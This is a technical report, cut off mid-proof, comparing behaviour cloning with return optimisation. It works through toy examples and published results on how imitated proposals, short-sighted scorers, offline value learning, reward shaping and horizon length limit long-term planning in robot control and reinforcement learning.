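# Behaviour cloning versus return optimisation: how imitated proposals limit long-term planning

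## Imitation, planning and long-term return: the basic problem

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a model to reproduce the actions that a person or program took in recorded situations. Return optimisation adjusts a model's behaviour to increase the total reward it receives, usually by reinforcement learning. Many systems add a planner, which compares several candidate actions or action sequences by their predicted outcomes and picks one. The candidates often come from a behaviour-cloned model. Engineers have built systems of this kind for robots, board games, chemical synthesis, driving and language-model reasoning.

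A model that copies choices that look good one step ahead will seldom generate a plan whose benefit arrives late, and a planner that draws its candidates from that model cannot pick a plan that is missing from them. How much this reduces long-term return depends on what the model copied, how many candidates the planner draws and how it ranks them.

### Rewards, returns and a small example

This report uses vocabulary from reinforcement learning, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is what the system does in that state. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and gives a numerical reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is its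 total reward. The horizon is the number of future steps that a task, a training target or an estimate takes into account.

In a simple example, an agent makes three choices in a row, each either "quick" or "invest". Quick gives a reward of 1 immediately. Invest gives 0, but choosing it all three times gives a reward of 10 at the end. Of the eight possible plans, the all-invest plan returns 10, the all-quick plan returns 3, and every mixture returns 1 or 2. Reward on the best plan is sparse, meaning zero at most steps, and delayed, meaning it arrives well after the actions that earned it.

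Researchers use larger tasks with the same structure as tests. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) describes RiverSwim, in which a swimmer moves along a chain of six states. The swimmer gets a reward of 5 for swimming with the current at the near end, 10,000 for swimming against it at the far end, and nothing in between. Attempts to swim upstream usually fail. A swimmer that collects only the small reward still gets 1,000 per episode, so this poor policy looks adequate until someone finds the good one.

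A value function estimates the future return from a given state. In the example, the best possible value after one invest is 10, and after one quick it is 2. Values depend on the policy, though, so the same state can have very different values under different policies.

### Copying choices and optimising return

Behaviour cloning starts from a dataset $D$ of state–action pairs. In the form that *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) gives, it looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions most probable:

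$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The log-likelihood loss is the same quantity with a minus sign. Return optimisation has a different objective, the expected return over an episode of $H$ steps:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right]$$

The cloning objective does not include reward. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) compare the two and state explicitly that the "expert" behind the data can be any policy, good or bad. The cloned model learns to imitate that policy, whatever its quality.

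Now suppose that a rule labels each choice in the example with the option that has the larger gain one step ahead. One-step gain is a proxy target, a quantity that is easy to measure early and stands in for the return. Quick always gains 1 and invest gains 0, so every label is "quick". Suppose also that the trained model assigns 95% probability to quick and 5% to invest at each choice.

This is a good clone by the usual measures. Its output matches the labelled choice 95% of the time (its imitation accuracy), against 50% for a model that picks at even odds. Its loss per choice is 0.05, against 0.69 for the even-odds model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, as the average log ratio of their probabilities. Over the three choices, it is 0.15 between the labels and the clone, against 2.08 for the even-odds model. The clone also earns slightly more when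 it acts alone, averaging 2.85 per episode against the even-odds model's 2.75.

One might expect return optimisation to repair the clone straight away. It need not. If a policy invests with probability $p$ at each choice, its expected return is

$$J(p) = 3(1-p) + 10p^3$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. But the slope of this curve is negative until $p$ reaches about 0.32. A learner that starts from the clone's 5% and follows the slope will invest less and less, and will end at a return of 3. From even odds the same learner climbs to 10. The objective is correct in both cases, and the starting point decides the result.

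### Proposal model and scorer

A planner combines a learned proposal model, which supplies the candidates or the probabilities that steer the search, with a scorer, which estimates how good each candidate is. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) describes the common recipe, in which the planner draws a set of candidate trajectories from the proposal model, estimates the return of each, and executes the first action of the best one. The planner then repeats the procedure from the next state. An imitation prior is a proposal model trained by behaviour cloning, or a cloned policy that serves only as a reference.

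There are good reasons to use imitation to propose actions. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (Qi, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) describes a planner whose first actions are suggested by an imitation policy, trained with an adversarial method rather than plain cloning. The planner simulates what follows each action, adds up the learned rewards over a fixed number of steps, and uses a value function to estimate the return after that. On Hopper, a simulated walking task, its average return was 3,633, about the level of the expert. When random actions replaced the imitation policy and the learned reward stayed the same, the return fell to 319. Most random action sequences are useless, so a planner that can try only a limited number of sequences wastes most of its samples on bad ones.

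In the quick/invest example the imitation prior does the opposite of helping. The probability that the clone proposes three invests is $0.05^3 = 0.000125$, or one in 8,000. Give the planner a perfect scorer, so that it always recognises the best plan in its sample. With $N$ independent samples the chance that the best plan is among them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000125)^N$$

With 100 samples, the chance of finding the best plan is about 1.2%. Otherwise the planner chooses three quicks, so its expected return is about 3.1. With 10,000 samples, the chance rises to about 71% and the expected return to about 8.0. The even-odds model proposes the best plan one time in eight, so 100 samples will almost certainly include it.

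| Proposal model | Matches the labels | Return acting alone | 100 samples, perfect scorer | 10,000 samples, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, 5% on invest | 95% | 2.85 | about 3.1 | about 8.0 |
| Even odds | 50% | 2.75 | about 10 | about 10 |

So the model that is worse at copying, and slightly worse at acting, is far better at proposing plans because it has better coverage, meaning that it gives more probability to plans with high return. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this exact for best-of-$N$ sampling, where a model draws $N$ answers and a reward picks the best. It proves that how far best-of-$N$ falls short depends, up to constant factors, on how often the answers of a policy that does the task well are at least $N$ times less probable under the model than under that policy. This ratio is 8,000 for the clone and 8 for the even-odds model,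 so the clone gains almost nothing from drawing far fewer than 8,000 samples.

Their experiments on a graph-reasoning task suggest that the gap between copying and coverage is not limited to toy examples. As training went on, KL divergence from the data kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. Their theory mostly favours imitation, since it shows that likelihood training tends to produce good coverage of the data, but it assumes that the data already contain good answers at some reasonable rate. The one-step labels break that assumption because they contain no invests. The clone covers these labels very well, giving probability 0.86 to three quicks.

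Giving every action equal probability doesn't solve the problem in general either. In DeepSea, another test task in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, the treasure lies at the end of a sequence of $N$ correct moves. A random policy finds it with probability $2^{-N}$, which is about one in a million for 20 moves. Long tasks need proposals that carry some information about which actions lead to later rewards. One way to get such proposals is distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the output of a slower or stronger procedure. If a long search has found the three invests, the proposal model can learn to suggest them directly.

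### A short-sighted scorer

The discussion so far has assumed that the scorer gives the best plan the highest score. Suppose instead that the scorer adds up only the immediate rewards and leaves out the 10 at the end. Choosing quick three times then scores 3, while choosing invest three times scores 0, the lowest of all eight plans.

Drawing more samples makes the planner less likely to pick the best plan, three invests. It picks that plan only if every candidate it samples is three invests. Under the even-odds model, the probability of this is 1/8 for one sample and $(1/8)^N$ for $N$ samples. As the search budget grows, the return settles at 3.

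A scorer that counts rewards all the way to the end can still go wrong if it uses a value function estimated from the clone's behaviour. After a first invest, the clone will almost certainly go back to quick, so the estimate for investing first is about 1.9, compared with 2.9 for taking quick first. Both estimates correctly predict what the clone would earn, but they are the wrong ones to use for finding a better plan.

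Working planners often have a gap of this sort by design. *MA-WAM* (2026), a planner for several agents acting together, ranks its candidates by predicted reward over a fixed number of steps, although its policy's objective is return over an unlimited future. Whether this does harm depends on how much of the reward comes after those steps.

### Four causes of loss

When a planner built on imitation falls short, at least four different things could be responsible, and they call for different repairs.

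The choices that behaviour cloning copies may be short-sighted. More data and a larger network only reproduce them more faithfully. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) reports a close parallel. Its full model learned which action leads towards goals up to 50 frames away, while a restricted version learned from short-sighted labels, with goals only one frame away. The restriction cut success by an average of 42 percentage points across four simulated tasks. A wider, deeper network with the same restriction did slightly worse still.

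The copy may be imperfect. Suppose the demonstrator always invests and the clone slips to quick 5% of the time. The clone then completes the plan with probability 0.86 and earns about 8.7 instead of 10. Its imitation accuracy is 95%, the same as before. This is a reason to distrust that number unless one also knows whose choices the model copied. Slips like these accumulate over longer tasks.

A dataset may miss needed actions even when the demonstrator sometimes takes them. If a demonstrator invests 5% of the time, a record of 20 opening choices has about a 36% chance of containing no investment. A clone that reproduces the observed frequencies then gives investing a probability of zero, so no number of samples will recover it. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that in some tasks, unless the dataset is large enough, at least half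 of all possible datasets yield a clone that leaves out some action needed to match the demonstrator. If the clone keeps every action but may give an action as little as a fraction $\gamma$ of the demonstrator's probability, finding that action takes up to $1/\gamma$ times as many samples as it would from the demonstrator.

Finally, the scorer may measure the wrong thing. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a planner that had to reach a goal in a simulated pair of rooms. It scored candidates by the distance between the model's internal encodings of the predicted end state and the goal. This encoding distance stopped growing when the true distance reached about 80 units and shrank beyond about 120, so moving away from a far goal could improve the score. Singh kept the model and the source of candidates the same but replaced the scorer with one trained to estimate how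 many steps apart two states were. Success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%. This is one toy environment, and on a second set of model weights the same kind of scorer raised success only from 14% to 34%, while a cruder one based on position reached 70%.

Proposals and scores can fail independently, so it makes sense to test them separately. *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* (Li, Jafari and Matta, 2026) does this on a ball-pushing task. Two of the models tested predicted the ball's position six steps ahead about equally well, with errors of 14.3 and 15.3 millimetres. But when each model acted directly on its own proposals, one succeeded in 81 of 90 episodes and the other in 49. Li and colleagues note that scoring, however accurate, can only choose among the actions proposed.

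A planner's logs do not show whether its search or its scorer caused a failure. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving the scorer a plan known to work. If that plan ranks above every candidate the planner tried, the search was at fault, and if some failed candidate ranks at least as high, the scorer was. On PushT, where a simulated pusher moves a T-shaped block, the known plan ranked highest in 17 of 20 failures. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it never did. Quadrupling the size of the search improved real outcomes only in the settings where search had been the problem. The planners tested drew candidates from a general-purpose optimiser rather than a cloned model, but the check works the same way for either.

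Whether proposals or scoring limits a planner varies from system to system. *pico-WAM* (2026) tested combinations of exact and learned components in one planner. Exact scoring with learned proposals raised its task measure by 12.2 points, while generating proposals with the exact simulator and scoring them with the learned component brought no detectable gain. In general, a planner's result can be divided into the quality of the best candidate in the pool and the loss from choosing a different one. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses this division to compare sources of candidates.

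### When imitation is the sensible choice

Behaviour cloning can still work well when the demonstrators are good at the task over its whole length, because copying them also copies their foresight, without anyone having to write it down. With a demonstrator who always invests, for example, the clone described above proposes the best plan 86% of the time and hardly needs a planner.

Foster and colleagues point out that cloning also removes the need for trial-and-error exploration, which tends to make training more stable and reduce the amount of data it needs. For a robot working near people, exploration can be dangerous as well as slow. But Gammelli and colleagues note that reinforcement learning may be the better method when a good simulator makes experience easy to generate, or when the experts are inconsistent.

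Return optimisation also needs a reward, which can be hard to specify. Showing a robot how to grasp a cup, for example, is often easier than writing a formula for a good grasp. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite a proof that, with demonstrations but no reward information, no method improves on plain cloning by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. An unreliable reward can be worse than none, because a planner that searches widely will tend to find the plans whose scores are most inflated. On new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues got better results by averaging similar demonstrations and ignoring the model (127 of 168 solved) than by using the model to choose among them (at most 87).

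If the 10 is a bookkeeping error and never arrives, the clone acting alone still earns 2.85. The planner with 10,000 samples and full confidence in its scorer still picks three invest actions 71% of the time, and its expected return drops to about 0.9.

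## Recorded data with late rewards: copying against learning values

Some policies act without a planner and learn only from a fixed record of earlier episodes. Offline reinforcement learning is return optimisation from such a record. The learner cannot try an action to see what happens, so it depends on the logging policy, which is the person, script or earlier model that chose the recorded actions. When reward comes only at the end of an episode, the record does not show which earlier actions led to it.

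Plain cloning, the simplest method, imitates every episode, whatever its return. Top-percentage cloning imitates only the few per cent of episodes with the highest returns. Return-conditioned imitation uses every episode but trains the model to predict each action from the state and the return that followed. At run time the user asks for a high return, and the model produces the actions that went with high returns in the recorded data.

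With unlimited data, return-conditioned imitation has an exact form, which Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive from Bayes' rule. If $\beta$ is the logging policy and $g$ the requested return, the learned policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

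So the model takes the logging policy's habits and raises the probability of actions that often preceded a return of $g$.

### Combining episodes

Suppose the record holds three episodes.

| Log | Path | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | from A right to B, then down | 0 |
| 2 | from A left, then the episode ends | 0.3 |
| 3 | from C to B, then up | 1 |

The best plan from A is to go right and then up, which returns 1. No logged episode contains the whole plan, although log 1 has the first half and log 3 has the second.

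Return-conditioned imitation doesn't find this plan. The best return recorded from A is 0.3, and every episode that earned it went left there, so the model goes left and earns 0.3. Asking for a return of 1 at A doesn't help. No episode from A returned 1, so the formula divides zero by zero, and a neural network's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

Value backup works from the end of the episodes towards the start. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. With $s'$ for the next state,

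$$Q(s,a) = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

At B, up is worth 1 and down is worth 0, so B is worth 1. Going right from A leads to B, so right is also worth 1, while left is worth 0.3. The learner therefore goes right and then up. Researchers call this stitching because it joins pieces of different episodes.

| Method | Choice at A | Expected return from A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | left or right, evenly | 0.4 |
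| Cloning the best two logs | left | 0.3 |
| Return-conditioned imitation, target 0.3 | left | 0.3 |
| Value backup | right, then up | 1 |

Plain cloning beats both methods that use returns, because it sometimes happens to go right and then up. Estimating values is not enough by itself. A model fitted to whole-episode returns would give right a value of 0 at A, because the only episode that goes right from A, log 1, has a return of 0. The gain comes from passing value back through B, where the two episodes meet.

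### When return-conditioned imitation is optimal

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return-conditioned imitation comes close to its target under three conditions. The first is return coverage: from every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of logged episodes must achieve exactly the requested return. The environment must also be nearly deterministic, departing from its usual next state or reward with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. Finally, the target must stay consistent, falling by the reward received after each step. For an episode of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall from the target is then at most

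$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

The learned policy is optimal if $\epsilon$ is zero, $\alpha$ is above zero and the target equals the best achievable return from each start. The three-log example is deterministic but has no coverage at A for a target of 1.

The bound weakens quickly as episodes that hit the target become rarer in the log. Suppose episodes last 10 steps and the environment departs from its usual behaviour once in a thousand steps. If a tenth of the logged episodes hit the target, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one in a thousand did, the bound is about 100, so it guarantees nothing.

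Their counterexamples show that the conditions matter even with unlimited data. In one, a safe action always returns $1-\epsilon$, while a gamble returns 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise 0. A model given a target return of 1 always gambles, because the safe action never returns exactly 1. Lowering the target fixes this, but in another counterexample no target works. The good action returns 1 with probability $1-\epsilon$ and the bad one with probability $\epsilon$, but the logging policy chose the good action only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. Both actions therefore produce returns of 1 equally often in the data, so a model given a target of 1 picks each action half the time.

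Copying actions conditioned on a requested return can take a lot of data even when the task is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task with four states in which the better first choice leads to larger rewards, but the logging policy rarely collects them, so modest returns are more common after the worse choice. For the model to pick the better choice, the user must request a return above $H/2$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The number of episodes needed to see such a return grows as $10^{H/2}$, which is ten billion for 20 steps. Value backup needs only examples of the individual transitions.

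They found the same pattern with neural networks. In one test, a point moved across a plane towards a goal, and the logs came from a biased random walk. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, hardly any logged episode had a positive return, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one. These models did well when reward rose smoothly towards the goal. On recorded human demonstrations of a pen-turning task, where the data were good but narrow, return-conditioned imitation matched or beat the value-learning methods.

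### Imitating relabelled successes

A related method uses an outcome in place of the return. The learner collects episodes while attempting various tasks, relabels each episode with something it achieved, and then imitates it as a demonstration of that task. If a robot aims for the left shelf but reaches the right one, the episode becomes a demonstration of reaching the right shelf. Since even failed attempts provide demonstrations, one might expect repeated rounds to produce steady improvement.

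Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, prove that imitating relabelled episodes can make policies worse. They analyse the method as two steps. Pooling the episodes averages the policies for the different tasks, and relabelling then reweights the pooled actions by how often each led to the desired outcome. The second step improves on the average, but the average can be so much worse than the original task-specific policies that the final result is still worse than they were.

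For example, action $x$ might produce outcome 1 with probability 0.8 and outcome 2 with probability 0.2, while action $y$ does the reverse. An agent that always takes $x$ when the goal is outcome 1 and $y$ when the goal is outcome 2 succeeds 80% of the time. If its data contains equal numbers of attempts at each goal, and each episode is labelled with the outcome it reached, 80% of the episodes labelled "outcome 1" contain $x$. The other 20% contain $y$ and reached outcome 1 by chance. A model that imitates all these episodes takes $x$ only 80% of the time when asked for outcome 1, so it succeeds with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

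In Eysenbach and colleagues' example, the loss is about 13%, and they prove that in some environments repeated rounds keep making the policy worse. More data or a larger network would not help, because the problem is the distribution that the model copies. The damage is greatest when tasks pass through the same states but need different actions there. Averaging does no harm when the tasks visit separate states, and it can reduce noise when they need similar actions. Eysenbach and colleagues also give a modified version that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

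### How copying errors grow with the horizon

Even with a good demonstrator, a clone's slips add up over a long task. Suppose it errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. In the worst case one slip takes it somewhere the demonstrations never went, as when a car drifts out of its lane, and it earns nothing more. If each step can pay 1, a slip at step $t$ costs the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, and the expected loss is at most

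$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon\,(H-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, such a clone loses about 5 points in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. Ross and Bagnell published this quadratic bound in 2010 and showed that the loss does grow this way in some tasks.

Foster and colleagues reply that the bound is too pessimistic for cloning with the log-likelihood loss, the version most people use. For a deterministic expert $\pi^E$ and $n$ demonstrated episodes, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone $\hat\pi$ satisfies

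$$J(\pi^E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible return and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model could represent. The horizon does not appear in the bound. The proof counts at most $R$ in lost return for each episode in which the clone disagrees with the expert at any step. The log-likelihood loss adds up over all the steps of an episode, so keeping it low limits the chance of any disagreement, however long the episode is.

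The result assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly and that it shares parameters across time steps, as most neural networks do. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with the horizon. If every step can give a reward of 1, then $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows linearly with the horizon, which is still slower than quadratic growth. For a stochastic expert, the error can shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and in the worst case with a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed again grows as $H^2$. In Foster and colleagues' experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with returns scaled to the same range, longer episodes did not make the clones worse.

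Both bounds compare the clone with its expert, not with the best possible policy. If the demonstrator in the quick/invest example always takes "quick", a perfect copy has a gap of zero under either bound.

### Cloning against offline reinforcement learning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, do measure the gap to the best policy. They consider tasks whose total return is at most 1, such as those with a single reward for success. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state–action pair and how often that pair appears in the record. $C$ is 1 if the best policy produced the data, and it rises as the record covers that policy's behaviour less well. With $|S|$ states and $N$ recorded transitions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bounds on the gap are

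$$\text{cloning: } (C-1)H + \frac{|S|H}{N} \qquad\quad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C|S|H}{N}$$

Both parts of the offline reinforcement learning bound shrink as the amount of recorded data grows, but the first part of the cloning bound does not, because it comes from copying an imperfect demonstrator. When $C$ is exactly 1, cloning achieves the best worst-case rate possible for any method, so learning values brings no general advantage.

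Value learning can still outperform cloning on expert data when only a few states are critical. A robot crossing an open room can take many directions without harm, but it must steer precisely through a doorway. Rewards let a value learner quickly find good-enough actions in the open room, while a clone is trained to match the expert's exact choices everywhere. This advantage disappears along a cliff edge, where any mistake is fatal.

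More surprisingly, if noisy data still covers what the best policy does, Kumar and colleagues' bound for offline reinforcement learning grows with $\sqrt{H}$, whereas their bound for cloning the same amount of expert data grows with $H$. They tested this with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions that the data do not support. This matters offline because the learner cannot try an overrated action and find out that it is bad. The figures below are success rates on three simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards.

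| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The middle column separates the effect of the method from the effect of the data. Switching from cloning to value learning on expert data helped somewhat, and replacing the expert data with noisy data helped far more. Failed attempts show which deviations matter and what happens after them, and this information is missing from a record of clean successes.

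This result does not establish a general ranking of cloning and CQL. On expert data in a large maze, cloning succeeded 4.8% of the time and tuned CQL never did. On human demonstrations of opening a door, cloning scored 86.3% and CQL scored 79.1%. Without careful tuning, CQL was often worse than cloning. In a medium maze, CQL reached 20.8% untuned and 55.9% tuned, while cloning reached 53.2%. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without running the robot but used test runs to choose the best cloned policy, which favoured cloning.

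They also examined a halfway method, which estimates the logging policy's values and improves on that policy once. This works in the three-log example because the logging policy earns 0.5 on average from B, more than the 0.3 for going left. If the record held four downs for every up, B would be worth only 0.2 under that policy, and the improved policy would still go left at A. But it would choose up at B, so a second round of estimation would value B at 1 and correct the choice at A. On seven Atari games, full offline reinforcement learning clearly beat the one-round method.

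### Moving late reward earlier

Value backup carries the final reward to earlier states by updating estimates. One can instead change the rewards themselves by adding an immediate reward for good early actions. But a poorly chosen bonus changes the task. For example, a bonus of 0.8 for going left from A would raise that path's return to 1.1 and make it the best path.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and replaces the reward $r$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

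$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight on reward one step later. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Over an episode each potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so all the intermediate terms cancel. If final states have potential zero, what remains is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t - \Phi(s_0)$$

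The subtracted term depends only on the state where the episode started. Applying the same argument from any later state gives $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, so the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount and their order doesn't change.

A good potential can make even a short-sighted learner choose well. Suppose there is no discounting and A, B and C each have a potential of 1, their best achievable return. Going right from A then gives an immediate reward of 0, and going left gives −0.7. At B, going up gives 0 and going down gives −1. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore follows the best plan. But this potential is the optimal value function, which is what the learner was trying to find. A rougher guess doesn't change the optimal plan, but may not help much in finding it.

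Return redistribution learns which steps of an episode to assign the reward to. In methods such as RUDDER, by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, a model predicts the final return as the episode unfolds, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction. If the redistributed rewards in every episode still add up to the original return, each policy's expected return is unchanged, so the same policies remain optimal.

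Suppose the prediction at each state is the average return of the logged episodes that passed through it, which gives 0.15 at A and 0.5 at B. Going right from A then gets a credit of 0.35, even though the episode it comes from returned nothing, and going left gets 0.15. The step down from B gets −0.5. Using this predictor is equivalent to shaping with the logging policy's values as the potential, so it has the same weakness as the halfway method. If the log had four downs for every up at B, the prediction there would fall to 0.2 and going left would get the larger credit.

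Shaping and redistribution don't help return-conditioned imitation as long as it conditions on the total for the whole episode. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the totals of logs 1 and 2, and redistribution doesn't change them. Log 2 still has the highest total of the episodes from A, so the model still goes left.

### When value learning fails as the horizon grows

Value backup also has a problem with long horizons. Most offline methods update one step at a time, so each estimate relies on the next, and a reward 4,000 steps away must pass through 4,000 estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data would overcome this. They recorded up to a billion transitions for each of four hard simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They tried four standard methods, including a form of cloning. None solved all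 four tasks, and all failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Making the network up to 35 times larger for one of the value-learning methods helped on some tasks but did not solve the cube task.

To isolate the cause, they used a combination lock, a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other returns it to the start. Learners with one-step and 64-step updates had similar training errors, but the one-step learner's values were much less accurate, and their error grew with distance from the end. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that, on such a chain, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors after it. If those errors are independent noise, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the horizon. A typical error of 0.1 per step, which looks small in training, then becomes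 6.4 over 4,096 steps.

Longer updates add up the logged rewards for $n$ steps before relying on another estimate, which leaves fewer links in the chain. But they also inherit whatever mistakes the logging policy made in those steps. A two-step update from A follows log 1 through right and then down and gives right a value of 0, so the stitching is lost. Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate formula for the squared error at the start of an episode:

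$$\text{error}^2 \approx \frac{H}{n}\,L + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2$$

$L$ is the average squared training error, and $\bar{A}$ measures how much worse the logged actions are, on average, than those of the policy whose values the learner estimates. Raising $n$ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. On the combination lock, 64-step updates worked well with clean data but failed when as few as 0.2% of the logged actions were wrong. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) adds that multi-step updates make it unclear which policy the values describe. Methods that cut off the return after a fixed number of steps can also miss later penalties. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) construct tasks where the penalty for greedy choices falls just after the cut.

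Several methods from 2026 therefore vary the length of the update. Xu and colleagues extend an update through a logged action only if that action's estimated value is at least as high as that of the best of several actions sampled from a cloned model. In the example, this rule would stop the update before the step down. About 77% of their updates still covered a single step, so most of the benefit came from choosing which updates to extend. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) trains a policy to choose an intermediate goal and the number of steps to it, and reports better results than fixed-length methods across 50 tasks.

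*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps one-step updates but uses logged sequences to limit the value estimates. A logged sequence shows that its return was achievable, so it can raise a lower estimate without reducing a higher one. Log 1 would set a lower limit of 0 for going right from A and leave the value of 1 unchanged. A matching upper limit restrains estimates that grow too high. On a maze task that takes a simulated humanoid thousands of steps, one-step learning never succeeded. The success rate of multi-step learning peaked at 38.4% with four steps and fell to 6.1% with 64, while the new method reached 75.7%. In 14 of 15 one-step runs, the average value estimate rose above zero, although true values can't be positive in a task whose rewards are all 0 or −1.

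These success rates were measured after the agent had also practised in the environment, so they overstate what it can learn from the record alone. Across six groups of tasks, Xu and colleagues' method averaged 40% after learning from the record and 74% after further practice. In a giant maze for a four-legged robot, its success rate rose from 1% to 87%.

Park and colleagues' remedy, SHARSA, shortens the chain by planning in larger steps. A cloned model proposes several intermediate goals, a value function picks one, and a second cloned model chooses the actions to reach it. A variant that also uses values to choose the actions was the only method to make real progress on all four of their tasks, though it did not fully master any of them. In both versions, a cloned model again makes the proposals, here for goals, and the value function scores them.

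## Robot control: how the proposal model limits the planner's best score

Many planners for simulated robots separate proposing from scoring, as SHARSA does. They differ from SHARSA in that they choose among short sequences of actions, replan at every time step and keep learning from what the robot does. A learned policy supplies some of the sequences, and researchers have trained it on value estimates, on the planner's own choices, or on both.

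### Planning by sampling

A robot's action is a list of numbers, usually one per joint. The simulated humanoid in the hardest tests below needs 61 of them at every step, so a planner can't list the possible actions and has to sample. A common method is model predictive path integral control (MPPI). Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. Start with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over action sequences, which has a mean and a spread for each number at each of the next few steps.
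2. Draw many sequences, some from this distribution and a fixed share from the learned policy.
3. Roll each sequence out in a world model, which is a learned simulator of the robot and its surroundings. Add up the predicted rewards, and add a value estimate for the end of the sequence.
4. Give the best sequences weights that grow exponentially with their scores, and use the weights to compute a new mean and spread.
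5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then execute only the first action.
6. At the next time step, shift the finished plan forward by one step and start again from there.

For a sequence of $k$ steps, the score in step 3 is

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^k Q(s_k, a_k)$$

and the weight of sequence $i$ in step 4 is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(R_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(R_j/\lambda)}$$

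The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the planner favours the sequences with the top scores. If two sequences score 3 and 1, they get 88% and 12% of the weight at $\lambda = 1$, and 98% and 2% at $\lambda = 0.5$.

Planners of this kind often look only three steps ahead, so they depend heavily on the value estimate at the end.

### The ceiling on the planner's score

The exponential weights are the exact solution to an optimisation problem, and the solution shows how the proposals limit the planner. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that the planner draws plan $\tau$, and let $q$ be any distribution over plans that it might settle on. Suppose that the planner wants high scores but pays a penalty for moving away from its proposals. Serra-Gomez and Moerland (2026), in *GEM-MPC*, use a known upper limit on this penalised score:

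$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \;\le\; \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[\exp(R/\lambda)\right]$$

The right-hand side depends only on the proposals, the scores and $\lambda$, not on $q$, so no reweighting of the candidates can exceed it. The same formula applies to language-model training that penalises distance from a starting model.

The proof is short. Write $Z$ for $\mathbb{E}_p[\exp(R/\lambda)]$ and define

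$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,\exp(R(\tau)/\lambda)}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $R(\tau) = \lambda \log Z + \lambda \log \frac{q^*(\tau)}{p(\tau)}$. Putting this into the penalised score gives

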